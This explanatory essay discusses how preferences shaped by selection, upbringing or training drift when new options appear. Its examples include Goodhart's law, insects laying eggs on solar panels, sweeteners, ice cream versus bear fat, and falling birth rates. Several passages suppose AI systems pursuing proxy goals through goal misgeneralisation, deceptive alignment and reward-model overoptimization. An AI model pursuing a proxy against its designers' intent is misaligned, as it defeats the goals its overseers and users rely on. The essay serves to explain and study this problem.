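# How learned preferences drift when optimisation reaches unfamiliar options

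## Learned preferences and what changes when the options change

A learned preference is a disposition to choose some outcomes over others, produced by a process such as natural selection, upbringing, culture or machine training. That process can only work on the options that exist while it runs, so a disposition that served well among those options may lead to different outcomes once the agent meets new ones. Biologists study this as evolutionary mismatch, economists and statisticians as Goodhart's law, and AI researchers as a failure of trained systems to generalise the way their designers intended. Much of the current interest comes from the argument that, just as natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception, training that favours helpful behaviour might produce machines that pursue something else once they have the power to.

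The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such a ranking consists of. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. For insects and neural networks, it is practical to treat a preference as a disposition to choose, since an observer can record what an insect picks without first settling what it feels. But two different dispositions can produce the same choices as long as the options stay the same.

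A girl's parents praise her whenever she brings home good marks. The praise is the shaping process, and the target is what her parents want it to achieve, which is that she learns. After some years she cares about the marks themselves. Marks are a proxy for learning. The two went together at her school because teachers wrote new tests every term and nobody could do well without knowing the material. That school, with its subjects, its tests and the few choices it left her, is the training distribution. At university she can pick her own courses, and she takes the ones that give high marks for little work. Her preference hasn't changed and she satisfies it competently, but she learns less. The effect also depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard she searches. A student who compares the grade statistics of four hundred courses will find easier ones than a student who glances at five.

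Drift, the growing gap between what a preference leads to now and what it led to where it formed, can also happen because the preference itself changes. Suppose the university has no easy courses, but the girl's new friends think marks are childish, and after two years she agrees with them. One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine her back at her old school. The student who hunted for easy courses would again choose as she used to, but the student who stopped caring about marks would not.

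The line between the two is less sharp than this suggests. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable tastes can explain even fashion. In their view, people who gave up padded shoulders had wanted social distinction all along, and the clothes that confer it keep changing. Almost every apparent preference change is, on this account, an old preference applied to new options. The line also blurs because a preference may not cover an unfamiliar option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a ranking that reflection would fill in exactly one way from gaps that it could fill in several ways. If nothing in the girl's schooling settled how she ranks an easy course against a hard one, her first choice at university partly creates the preference it seems to reveal.

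### How training forms a preference in a machine

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turn an input into an output. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a number that says how bad an output is, and calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. They then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

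new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many times. In the simplest setting, the loss compares the output with a known right answer. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a known answer. The system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives the reward as a number, and the updates make the actions that led to high reward more probable in similar situations. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements.

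Training uses reward to adjust a system's weights, but nothing in the procedure requires the finished system to represent or pursue the reward. Training may leave behind any disposition that earned enough reward. Scott Alexander, in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), illustrates this with an imaginary robot. Engineers reinforce it whenever strawberries land in a metal bucket, and all the training happens on sunny days. The robot learns to throw strawberries at whatever gleams, so in the evening it throws them at a streetlight. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The engineers can add evening sessions, but the robot may still meet situations they did not anticipate, such as a man with a large red nose walking onto the field.

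While the weights of a system with learned preferences stay fixed, drift comes mainly from new situations. Further training can also change the preferences themselves.

### Searching harder and reaching further

Two small calculations separate effects that are easy to confuse. Each has a target and a proxy that works at first.

In the selection example, someone chooses the option with the highest score, where each score is the option's true quality plus measurement error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the score has variance 2. Quality accounts for half of that variance, so an option with score *s* has expected quality *s*/2. The expected score and quality of the chosen option then follow from the expected maximum of *n* normal draws, where *n* is the number of options.

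| Options to choose from | Expected score of the top scorer | Its expected quality | Expected quality of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Throughout the table, searching more options leads to a better choice. The best-scoring option out of 1,000 has about twice the quality of the best-scoring option out of 10. But the score overstates quality by 1.09 with 10 options and by 2.29 with 1,000, so someone who took the scores at face value would be more disappointed even though the chosen option was better. The shortfall against the truly best option also grows, from 0.45 to 0.95.

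Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and goal among the options above it shrinks towards zero, while the goal's expected value rises without limit. Their lemma for the rise in expected value assumes that quality varies more than error does, but the *s*/2 rule gives the same result directly when the variances are equal.

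Much depends here on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often extreme errors occur. If huge errors are rare but still far more common than huge quality, the top scorer out of a million options almost certainly has a huge error. If error and quality are also independent, that option's quality is close to average, so the search was useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, searching does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, and there the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. Oddly, the goal falls faster in their construction when the tail of the error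 is thinner. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which options have large errors as well as how often such errors occur.

In the signal example, which has no measurement error, an agent chooses the strength of a signal and prefers stronger ones. The benefit to the agent's designer equals the signal up to 10, but a signal of *x* above 10 brings a benefit of 20 − *x*. An agent that can only reach signals from 0 to 10 picks 10, which is also the best choice for the designer. Signal and benefit are equal over that range, so the agent looks perfectly aligned. If it can reach 12, it picks 12, and the benefit falls to 8. If it can reach 30, it picks 30, and the benefit falls to −10.

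This result does not require any change in the agent. More observation within the old range would not have helped, because an agent that wanted the benefit itself would also have picked 10 every time. The damage comes from adding options outside the old range, since searching harder within it only helps.

That difference affects whether anyone could have predicted the drift. In the selection example, someone who knows the variances can calculate the disappointment in advance from ordinary cases. In the signal example, ordinary cases show no sign of the turn at 10, so a forecaster would need data from beyond that point or an understanding of why the signal brought a benefit.

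### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

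The selection example illustrates the regressional variant. Selecting for a high score selects for both quality and error. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model treats the score as the goal plus normal noise, and they regard the problem as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and calls this variant the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, questions whether the variant belongs on the list. Its author takes Goodhart's name to suggest that something goes unexpectedly wrong, whereas some error is expected from an imperfect correlation.

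The objection is fair about surprise, because a chooser who applies the Bayesian correction halves every score, and the disappointment disappears. But halving every score doesn't change their order, so the chooser still picks the same option, with the same shortfall of 0.95.

The signal example illustrates the extremal variant, in which selecting for an extreme value of the proxy moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The model of the relationship may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Or the relationship itself changes at some point, as the link between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The turn at 10 is the second kind of change. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional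 and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and suggests that extremal effects will be harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows in scale.

Both variants require only selection among existing options, whereas the causal variant arises when somebody intervenes. If an operator keeps building windmills wherever a map shows strong wind, the windmills will eventually slow the wind that the map recorded. A proxy and a goal may also share a common cause, so that changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model might then learn to score length, and optimising against it would produce longer answers that are no better.

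In the adversarial variant, a second agent exploits the proxy for its own aims. In the standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as only supposedly historical, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

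The scheme fits learned preferences with one adjustment. Manheim and Garrabrant start from a regulator who has a goal and knowingly picks a measure to stand in for it. With a learned preference, the goal and the optimising may belong to different parties. The parents wanted their daughter to learn, but she is the one searching the course catalogue for easy marks. She isn't working against them, and she may not know that marks were a stand-in for learning. With natural selection, nobody has the goal, and "target" just means what selection favoured.

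### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for traits that meet a new environment, but they disagree about whether its definition should include harm. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial that dates from 2012, includes harm, defining a mismatch as a negative consequence of placing a trait that evolved in one environment into another. The tutorial's best-documented case is also an extremal Goodhart effect in the wild. Flying water insects find ponds by polarised light, but solar panels reflect such light more strongly than water, so the insects prefer the panels and lay their eggs on them. Adding white borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. This change to the options undid most of the damage without changing the insects' preference.

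Medical definitions of mismatch also include harm. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (2023) defines a mismatch as a condition that is more common or more severe because an organism is poorly adapted to a novel environment. One of its tests is whether the condition is more common or severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers usually use present-day subsistence societies as an imperfect proxy for the ancestral environment.

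On a neutral definition, evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that evolved in one environment operates in a different one, and the difference prevents or hinders the effects for which selection favoured it. This definition leaves open whether anyone is worse off. Mice on an island without cats still have the reflexes that once saved their ancestors from cats. The reflexes no longer serve that purpose, but the mice are better off without cats. People who live indoors and wear clothes burn more easily when they go out in the sun, yet few would give up houses and clothing to avoid this. The tutorial acknowledges that a trait can turn out neutral or beneficial in a new environment, but its definition of mismatch excludes such cases.

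The definitions also differ in the other direction. Birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals and die in large numbers when mammals arrive. Their fearlessness may have been an adaptation, or it may have arisen from mutations that were harmless while there were no predators. ProSocial World counts it as a mismatch either way. The neutral definition excludes the second case, because a trait that selection never favoured has no selected effect to lose.

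A definition of mismatch that includes harm needs a way to measure harm. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* (Griffiths and Bourrat, 2023) makes this explicit by defining a mismatch as a trait doing worse, by a given measure, in its actual environment than it would in a reference environment. The measure is usually biological fitness, but the tutorial also counts a disease of old age that hardly affects fitness, because it causes suffering. Fitness and welfare can conflict. A person with two children and a long, comfortable life may have lower fitness but far greater welfare than an ancestor who had nine children.

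With the neutral definition, we can first establish that a trait has stopped doing what selection favoured it for, and then ask who loses as a result. We can approach learned preferences in general the same way. The parents lose something when their daughter stops learning, and so does a designer whose machine throws fruit at streetlights. Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's contribution of gene copies to later generations, through its own offspring and its effects on relatives. A fall in it is a loss only to the very few people who care about gene copies.

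## Sweet taste, ice cream and the difficulty of predicting a preference

Human foragers who could tell a sugary plant from a poor one with a single bite got more energy for their effort and, on average, left more descendants. Selection therefore favoured a liking for sweetness, which babies don't have to learn. National Geographic's *Taste Is Chemistry* (2015) describes infants born with almost no brain above the brain stem who react to sweetness with what looks like joy. The target of selection was fitness. Sweetness usually came with energy, and energy usually served fitness, so sweetness was a proxy for energy, which was itself a proxy for fitness.

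The tongue detects sweetness with a receptor on the surface of taste cells, a protein made of two parts, T1R2 and T1R3. When a sugar molecule binds to it, the cell sends a signal towards the brain. The strength of the signal depends on how well the molecule fits, not on how much energy the body later gets from it. Sucralose is table sugar with chlorine atoms in place of three of its hydroxyl groups. It fits the receptor so well that it tastes about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, but most of it passes through the body unchanged. A soft drink with sucralose is no sweeter than one with sugar, so its sweetness is within the familiar range, but the manufacturer has raised the proxy, sweetness, without supplying the target, energy.

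In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that knowing how a mind was shaped tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson, paraphrasing their examples in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), lists sucralose alongside ice cream and sex with contraception. The history of sucralose partly supports their argument. Chemists in London had already made the compound when, in 1976, one of them misheard a request to test it as a request to taste it and found that it was sweet. Biologists identified the sweet receptor only around 2001. A chemist who knows the receptor can now predict which molecules will taste sweet by screening for those that fit it, but someone who knew only that our ancestors ate fruit could not have named sucralose. Knowledge of diet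 could still have supported a coarser prediction, that animals which eat almost no sugar may not be drawn to it. Cats live almost entirely on meat and show no interest in sugar, and their gene for T1R2, which forms part of the sweet receptor, is broken.

The tongue is also only the first of several sensors. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues at Columbia University gave mice a choice between water with sugar and water with acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Mice that could not taste sweetness developed the same preference, so it could not have come from the tongue. Cells in the intestine detect glucose and signal to the brain stem through the vagus nerve, and when the researchers silenced the neurons that receive this signal, the preference did not form. The mice had in effect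 learned from experience to correct for a misleading taste, without any further natural selection.

The correction is limited because the gut sensor also responds to a proxy. The mice came to prefer a molecule similar to glucose that the intestine absorbs but the body cannot burn. A second sensor makes an animal harder to fool, but a molecule that triggers both sensors still fools it.

Whether sweeteners are harmful depends on what people want from them. A 2022 World Health Organization review of randomised trials found that people who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kg lighter than those in comparison groups. The organisation still advised against relying on sweeteners for weight control, partly because long-term observational studies linked them to weight gain and disease. Those studies can be misleading because people who are already gaining weight are more likely to switch to diet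 drinks. Judging by the trials, sweetness without calories slightly helps people who already consume too many.

### Supernormal stimuli and modern food

Sucralose imitates a natural signal. An artificial object can also produce a stronger response than anything in nature, as the biologist Niko Tinbergen showed with gulls. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck counted chicks' pecks at models. In results from 1950, a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head.

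Tinbergen called such an object a supernormal stimulus. The chick responds to a few features, such as redness, contrast and a narrow shape, and the rod has these to a greater degree than a bill does. Wild nests contain no red rods, so chicks that would prefer one to their parent were at no disadvantage, and selection did not make the response more exact. The agent in the signal example was in the same position until it could reach signals above 10.

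People, unlike gull chicks, search for and manufacture their own stimuli. For a new flavour of Dr Pepper, the market researcher Howard Moskowitz had tasters compare 61 versions to find the amount of sweetness they liked best, which the food industry calls the bliss point. According to National Geographic, such work has produced a food environment far richer in pleasure than the one our ancestors evolved in. US surveys that measured height and weight found obesity in about 13% of adults in the early 1960s and about 40% in 2021–2023.

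Burnham and Phelan, writing on dietary fat, attribute heart disease and even the anomalies of behavioural economics to a mismatch between ancestral genes and industrialised life. This is plausible for diet, but it doesn't identify which property of modern food is responsible. Incomes, desk work and portion sizes changed over the same decades, so only an experiment can isolate the effect of the food itself.

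Kevin Hall, then a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the best-known trial of ultra-processed food and published it in 2019. Twenty adults with stable weight lived on a hospital ward for four weeks. They spent two weeks on a diet of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, and two weeks on minimally processed food, in random order. The meals on both diets offered the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, an increase of roughly a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed one.

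Hall had expected little difference, because the diets matched in nutrients. The participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, so a supernormal taste, the human equivalent of the red rod, may not be the main reason they ate more of the ultra-processed one. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had nearly twice as many calories per gram, because the researchers had matched fibre and overall energy density partly through the drinks. The drift may therefore occur because the signals that end a meal arrive too late or respond more to volume than to energy.

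The trial was small and short, and participants switched diets without a break. They could not choose between the diets, so the trial measured how much people eat of the food they are given and did not test what they would buy. Later trials found effects in the same direction, though the size varied considerably. In a Japanese crossover trial from 2024, nine overweight men ate about 810 more kilocalories a day during a week of ultra-processed food, and they chewed less. In 2025, researchers at University College London reported on 55 adults who received each type of diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets were designed to follow British nutritional guidelines, and participants lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food.

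The London result suggests that processing itself explains only part of the effect. Early results from a follow-up trial by Hall's group supported this, since people ate far less of an ultra-processed diet when the researchers made it less energy-dense and less palatable. Changing the options removed much of the problem, as it did with the white borders on solar panels.

### Aliens, bear fat and ice cream

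*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why selection produced taste buds instead of a desire for nutrition. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand what food does in the body. Genes that tied pleasure to a few tastes were much more likely to arise than genes that tied it to a concept of health. Knowledge of nutrition does sometimes change what people eat, according to a footnote in the essay. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the helpfulness of current chatbots shouldn't give hope, and he answered with the book's analogy to human evolution.

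Yudkowsky used to describe ice cream as a food with more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. A forum commenter checked this and found it false. Ice cream is typically about 20% sugar, 10% fat and 0.08% salt. Honey is 82% sugar, and animal fat is almost pure fat with about 0.15% salt, so hunters could have mixed three parts honey with seven parts fat to make a food with more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought the analogy had become more meaningful, because the appeal of ice cream now seemed to depend on details like coldness that nobody would have predicted.

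The book uses the objection as its example. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely enough to know that people crave sugar, fat and salt. They argue that the aliens would predict a taste for raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and would not predict ice cream.

The aliens' mistake would partly be to assume that more is always better. The same commenter cited an experiment in which people liked ice cream best at around 15% sugar and 15% fat. Melted ice cream and warm cola taste too sweet to many people. The commenter guessed that humans evolved to reject excessive sweetness, and that cold prevents this rejection while the sugar still reaches the blood. The evolutionary claim is speculation, but cold does weaken sweetness. TRPM5, a channel in taste cells that helps pass on the sweet signal, responds less strongly at low temperatures. An alien would need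 to know about that channel, a much more specific fact than the ancestral diet.

In November 2025 a blogger tested the prediction with a tasting. He mixed rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes and served it with bread and crackers at a writers' residency in California. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey. The bear fat averaged 8.5 out of 10, as did ice cream, which the respondents rated from memory. Three scored ice cream higher, two scored the bear fat higher, and one gave both a 10.

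The equal averages are weak evidence that people like the two foods equally. There were only six tasters, and their scores differed so much that a 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 2.2 points in favour of ice cream to 2.2 points in favour of bear fat. The tasters had also chosen to come, many of them knew the argument, and the blogger had bought good honey. Yudkowsky replied that the snack was not popular in supermarkets, and suspected that some of the tasters wanted to prove him wrong. But nobody gave the bear fat less than 7, which counts against the idea that the aliens' dish is absurd.

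The tasting tested whether people would accept the food when offered it, not whether they would choose to mass-produce it if they could make almost anything. An observer can predict acceptance correctly and still be wrong about mass production, because acceptance depends mainly on the preference, whereas mass production also depends on costs, competing options and habit. If the worry is what a powerful agent will do, predicting what it would choose to produce matters more. The agent would tolerate or even enjoy many things, so a list of them would not be enough to predict most of its behaviour.

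Several forum commenters replied that supply and digestion make ice cream much less surprising than the book suggests. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and don't live in herds, so nobody has domesticated them. They also eat some meat, which makes their fat far more expensive to produce than the fat of a grazing animal. A cow gives milk for years without being slaughtered. Large amounts of pure fat make people feel sick, but cream consists of tiny droplets of fat in water, which the stomach handles more easily. An alien who briefly considered farming would have ruled out bear fat and moved towards cream and plant sugar.

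This is a good reply to the bear example, but lard is cheap and easy to mix with honey and salt, and it has not become a popular dessert. The explanations also came from people who already knew the answer. One participant asked whether the same reasoning could predict a feature of the evolved world that the reasoner did not know about, and was largely told that nobody should forecast this way at all. A visitor who wanted to know what humans like would feed a few humans and watch. Moskowitz did this with his 61 formulas, and data from beyond the old range usually become available this way. This approach requires someone to run the test before the consequences become serious.

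Another commenter pointed out that if the supply argument is right, and people prefer bear fat but eat ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, then greater wealth and technology would lead them back to bear fat. The prediction based on human evolution would become more accurate as people became more powerful, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to illustrate. The commenter still agreed with them on the larger point. With much greater powers, people would probably not stop at any existing food. They might design new foods, alter their taste buds, or do without food and keep only the experience of eating.

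How predictable the preference looks therefore depends on how specific the prediction has to be. The aliens could have predicted that humans would like something sweet and fatty, which covers ice cream, maple-glazed bacon and bear fat with honey. To predict a frozen, whipped emulsion of milk fat, they would have needed to know a lot about cattle and taste cells. The coarse prediction is enough for some purposes. For example, a doctor can foresee that cheap sweet and fatty food will cause obesity without knowing the flavour.

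### Whether liking ice cream is a failure to generalise

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that nothing misgeneralised when people came to like ice cream. A person eats it, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the person becomes more likely to eat it again. Anyone who looked at which actions brought that person reward would predict the liking. On Pope's account, a person's training consists of their own lifetime, not their ancestors' lives. A child in a modern city and a child of hunter-gatherers are then separate copies of the human learning system that develop different preferences because they are trained on different data, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns a single trained system.

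Forum replies accepted that ice cream activates the reward circuitry during a person's lifetime, but they placed the gap between that circuitry and inclusive genetic fitness. Selection favoured the circuitry because it promoted fitness, and it does this less well in a world of cheap ice cream. One reply contrasted this with a person who enjoys ice cream, concludes that licking cold things is pleasant, and gets their tongue stuck to a metal pole in winter. That would be a misgeneralisation in Pope's sense, since licking the pole was never rewarded.

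Both descriptions are accurate because two processes are involved. Selection shaped the reward circuitry over many generations, and the circuitry shapes each person's tastes within a lifetime. The learning works as it should, but what the circuitry rewards has drifted from what improves fitness. Pope is right that this makes ice cream a poor model for goal misgeneralisation as researchers use the term. It resembles a case in which designers chose the wrong reward and the system learned it correctly.

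His way of predicting the liking is also limited, because it relies on a record of the reward somebody got from eating ice cream. Without that record, an observer would have to know how the circuitry responds to a food that doesn't exist yet, which was the aliens' problem from the start. Still, the observer would learn the answer from the first spoonful, whereas the effect on fitness might take generations to measure.

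### Competing drives and altered appetites

Someone who pursued only sweetness would eat sugar all day, which almost nobody does. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on a paper by Yohan John and colleagues. John and colleagues argue that any system that pursues a goal through a proxy risks over-optimising the proxy, and their examples include overeating and drug abuse. The commentary describes separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a deep brain region, for feeding, drinking, mating and other basic goals, and says that another region, the striatum, arbitrates between them like a parliament. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that the goals track fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction.

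The commentary presents no new data on eating, but the selection example shows when the argument should hold. If the chooser in that example averages four proxies with independent errors instead of relying on one, the error variance falls to a quarter, and the expected quality of the top scorer out of 1,000 rises from 2.29 to 2.90. Averaging changes nothing if all four proxies have the same error.

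Modern products often create errors that several drives share. A milkshake is sweet, fatty, cheap and quick to drink, and it can be part of an evening with friends, so it appeals to several drives at once. The drives that might count against it, such as concern for one's health in thirty years, respond weakly to a single milkshake. Having diverse drives protects best against options that satisfy one drive at the expense of the others, and food companies have a strong incentive to avoid making those.

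Satiety, the feeling of having had enough, is a more direct check. The stomach stretches, the gut releases hormones, and the desire to eat fades. In Hall's trial this limited overeating to about a fifth more food, even though the meals contained far more than anyone needed. But satiety also evolved when the available foods were different. In a study from 2000, 15 people added 450 kilocalories a day to their diet, for four weeks as jelly beans and for another four weeks as soft drinks. They ate correspondingly less of other things during the jelly bean weeks but not during the soft drink weeks. For most of human history, adults drank little besides water, so a check on liquid calories would have made little difference. Satiety is also partly specific to each food, so people who are full of one dish still have an appetite for a different one. This probably encouraged a varied diet when variety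 was scarce, and now it leads people to eat dessert after a filling meal.

Drugs have recently added another check. GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, reduces appetite and slows the emptying of the stomach, but it disappears from the blood within minutes. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptor and stays in the body for weeks. It is almost the opposite of sucralose, because it signals that food has arrived when none has.

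In a trial published in 2021, 1,961 overweight or obese adults took either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Those on semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight, against 2.4% on placebo. In an earlier crossover study, 30 people with obesity took the drug for twelve weeks. They ate 24% less when they could eat freely, reported fewer cravings, and showed less preference for fatty, energy-dense food. By 2025, about 12% of US adults had used semaglutide or similar injections to lose weight, according to a Gallup survey. The share with obesity in Gallup's surveys fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37% in 2025, though these figures rely on self-reported weight, and the drugs may not explain all of the fall.

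These patients have used a new drug to change an appetite instead of feeding it. Nobody could have predicted this from the appetite alone, without also knowing that people care about their health and looks and can want a smaller appetite. This does not restore the original target, since few people take semaglutide to have more descendants. The change also lasts only as long as the treatment. In a follow-up to the 2021 trial, participants who stopped taking the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

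## Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception lets people have sex without pregnancy, much as sucralose lets them taste sweetness without calories. Contraception affects fitness more directly, because it is meant to prevent births, while a diet drink rarely changes how many children somebody has. Writers often use it as their main example when they argue that human preferences no longer lead to the reproductive success that selection favoured them for. Their critics answer that the human population is larger than ever.

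A person's inclusive genetic fitness is the number of children they have plus the number of extra children their relatives have because of their help, with each child weighted by relatedness. A child inherits any given gene of its mother's with probability ½, and a niece or nephew shares it with probability ¼. If a woman raises two children and helps her sister raise two more than the sister could have raised alone, her fitness is 2 × ½ + 2 × ¼ = 1.5. A neighbour who raises three children and helps nobody has the same fitness, 3 × ½ = 1.5. A childless woman would have to help her siblings raise six extra children to match either of them.

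Selection changes the share of each gene variant in the population, so the number of children a couple raises means little without the average for comparison. A couple with two children halves its share of the next generation where the average is four, but increases its share where the average is 1.5.

### How sex, status and care led to children

Natural selection worked without anyone calculating their fitness. Wanting sex usually led to pregnancy, whether or not people wanted children. Status brought food, allies and partners, and parents who loved their children kept more of them alive. These drives were proxies for fitness, and as long as they reliably produced descendants, a separate wish for many descendants would have added little.

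Contraception lets people have sex without having children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) lists "adaptive lag" among several evolutionary explanations of small families. On this explanation, selection has not shaped human psychology to choose the best family size, but modern contraception now makes family size depend on that psychology.

The desire for sex alone cannot explain why people use contraception. A couple who use a condom want sex but do not want a child, at least for now. The condom only lets them act on both wishes, so any explanation of small families must also explain why people want few children.

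The pursuit of status is probably part of the explanation. The economist Tom Vogl describes how more skilled parents had more children than others before birth rates began to fall, and fewer afterwards. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining cited the later pattern as evidence against sociobiologists, who explained human behaviour by its effect on reproduction. As Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount, he observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children. If people seek status because it once led to descendants, pursuing it now often leads them to have fewer children.

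### Birth rates before and after the pill

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The world figure was around five in the early 1960s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest revision, puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size in the long run without migration, and more than half of all countries are now below that. According to the United Nations, nearly a fifth of countries are below 1.4, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain.

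In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that global fertility is probably below the replacement rate for the first time (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2 children per woman, because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026), while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

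Modern contraceptives cannot have started this decline. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century. In England and Wales, fertility fell from almost five births per woman in the 1870s to about two in the early 1930s. American women could not get the contraceptive pill until 1960. Earlier couples married late, abstained, practised withdrawal, used condoms or ended pregnancies. The pill made avoiding births much easier, but many couples had already managed it with worse methods.

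Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found no common explanation that fits the recent figures. The fall is now concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that births fall because educated women have too much to lose at work. They suggest that modern life as a whole makes it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none. The blogger who posted their abstract still considered birth control a possible explanation, since access to it has spread more slowly and with more difficulty than simple accounts suggest. Cultural change also contributes and can lower the number of children people want even where contraceptive methods and costs stay the same.

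Forecasters have had trouble predicting the fall in birth rates. Thomas Malthus, writing in 1798, expected people to have more children when food and wages allowed it, but the richest societies in history have some of the lowest birth rates. Even with modern data, the United Nations has had to revise its forecasts. In 2024 it put the chance that world population would peak within this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

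### A Swedish test over four generations

Low fertility might still serve fitness in the long run. Parents with two children can give each child more than parents with six can, and if the two do well enough, the smaller family will have more descendants after a few generations. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) looked for such a trade-off among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns, using church registers that covered three generations. They found one in landless families, where extra births brought diminishing returns because fewer of the children survived to have children of their own.

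Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether small families have an advantage in a modern society. They studied almost everyone born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, 13,672 people after exclusions. They used hospital and census records to find the size of the family in which each person grew up, and national registers to follow each person's descendants to the end of 2009.

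Some of these descendants were still young, so a simple count would have missed their future children. Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied each estimate by relatedness, which is ½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on, and added up the results. A grandchild expected to have two more children added ½ to the total. This total measures only the direct part of inclusive fitness, since it leaves out help given to siblings and their families.

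People who grew up with few siblings got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and most of these advantages were still visible among their grandchildren. The benefit was greatest when the family already had a high social position. But the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children. Among the original 13,672 people, estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children, without levelling off even in the largest families. The number of children that would have maximised fitness was far above the average of 1.7.

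Most of these people had finished having children before modern contraceptives arrived. Sweden approved the pill in 1964, when the youngest of them were about 35.

The result supports a hypothesis by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He proposed that selection made people strive for wealth and status and weigh these against having more children, because wealth and status used to predict how many children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can invest almost without limit in a child's education, while nearly every child survives anyway. Parents who follow the old preference still get the successful children they want, but they end up with fewer descendants.

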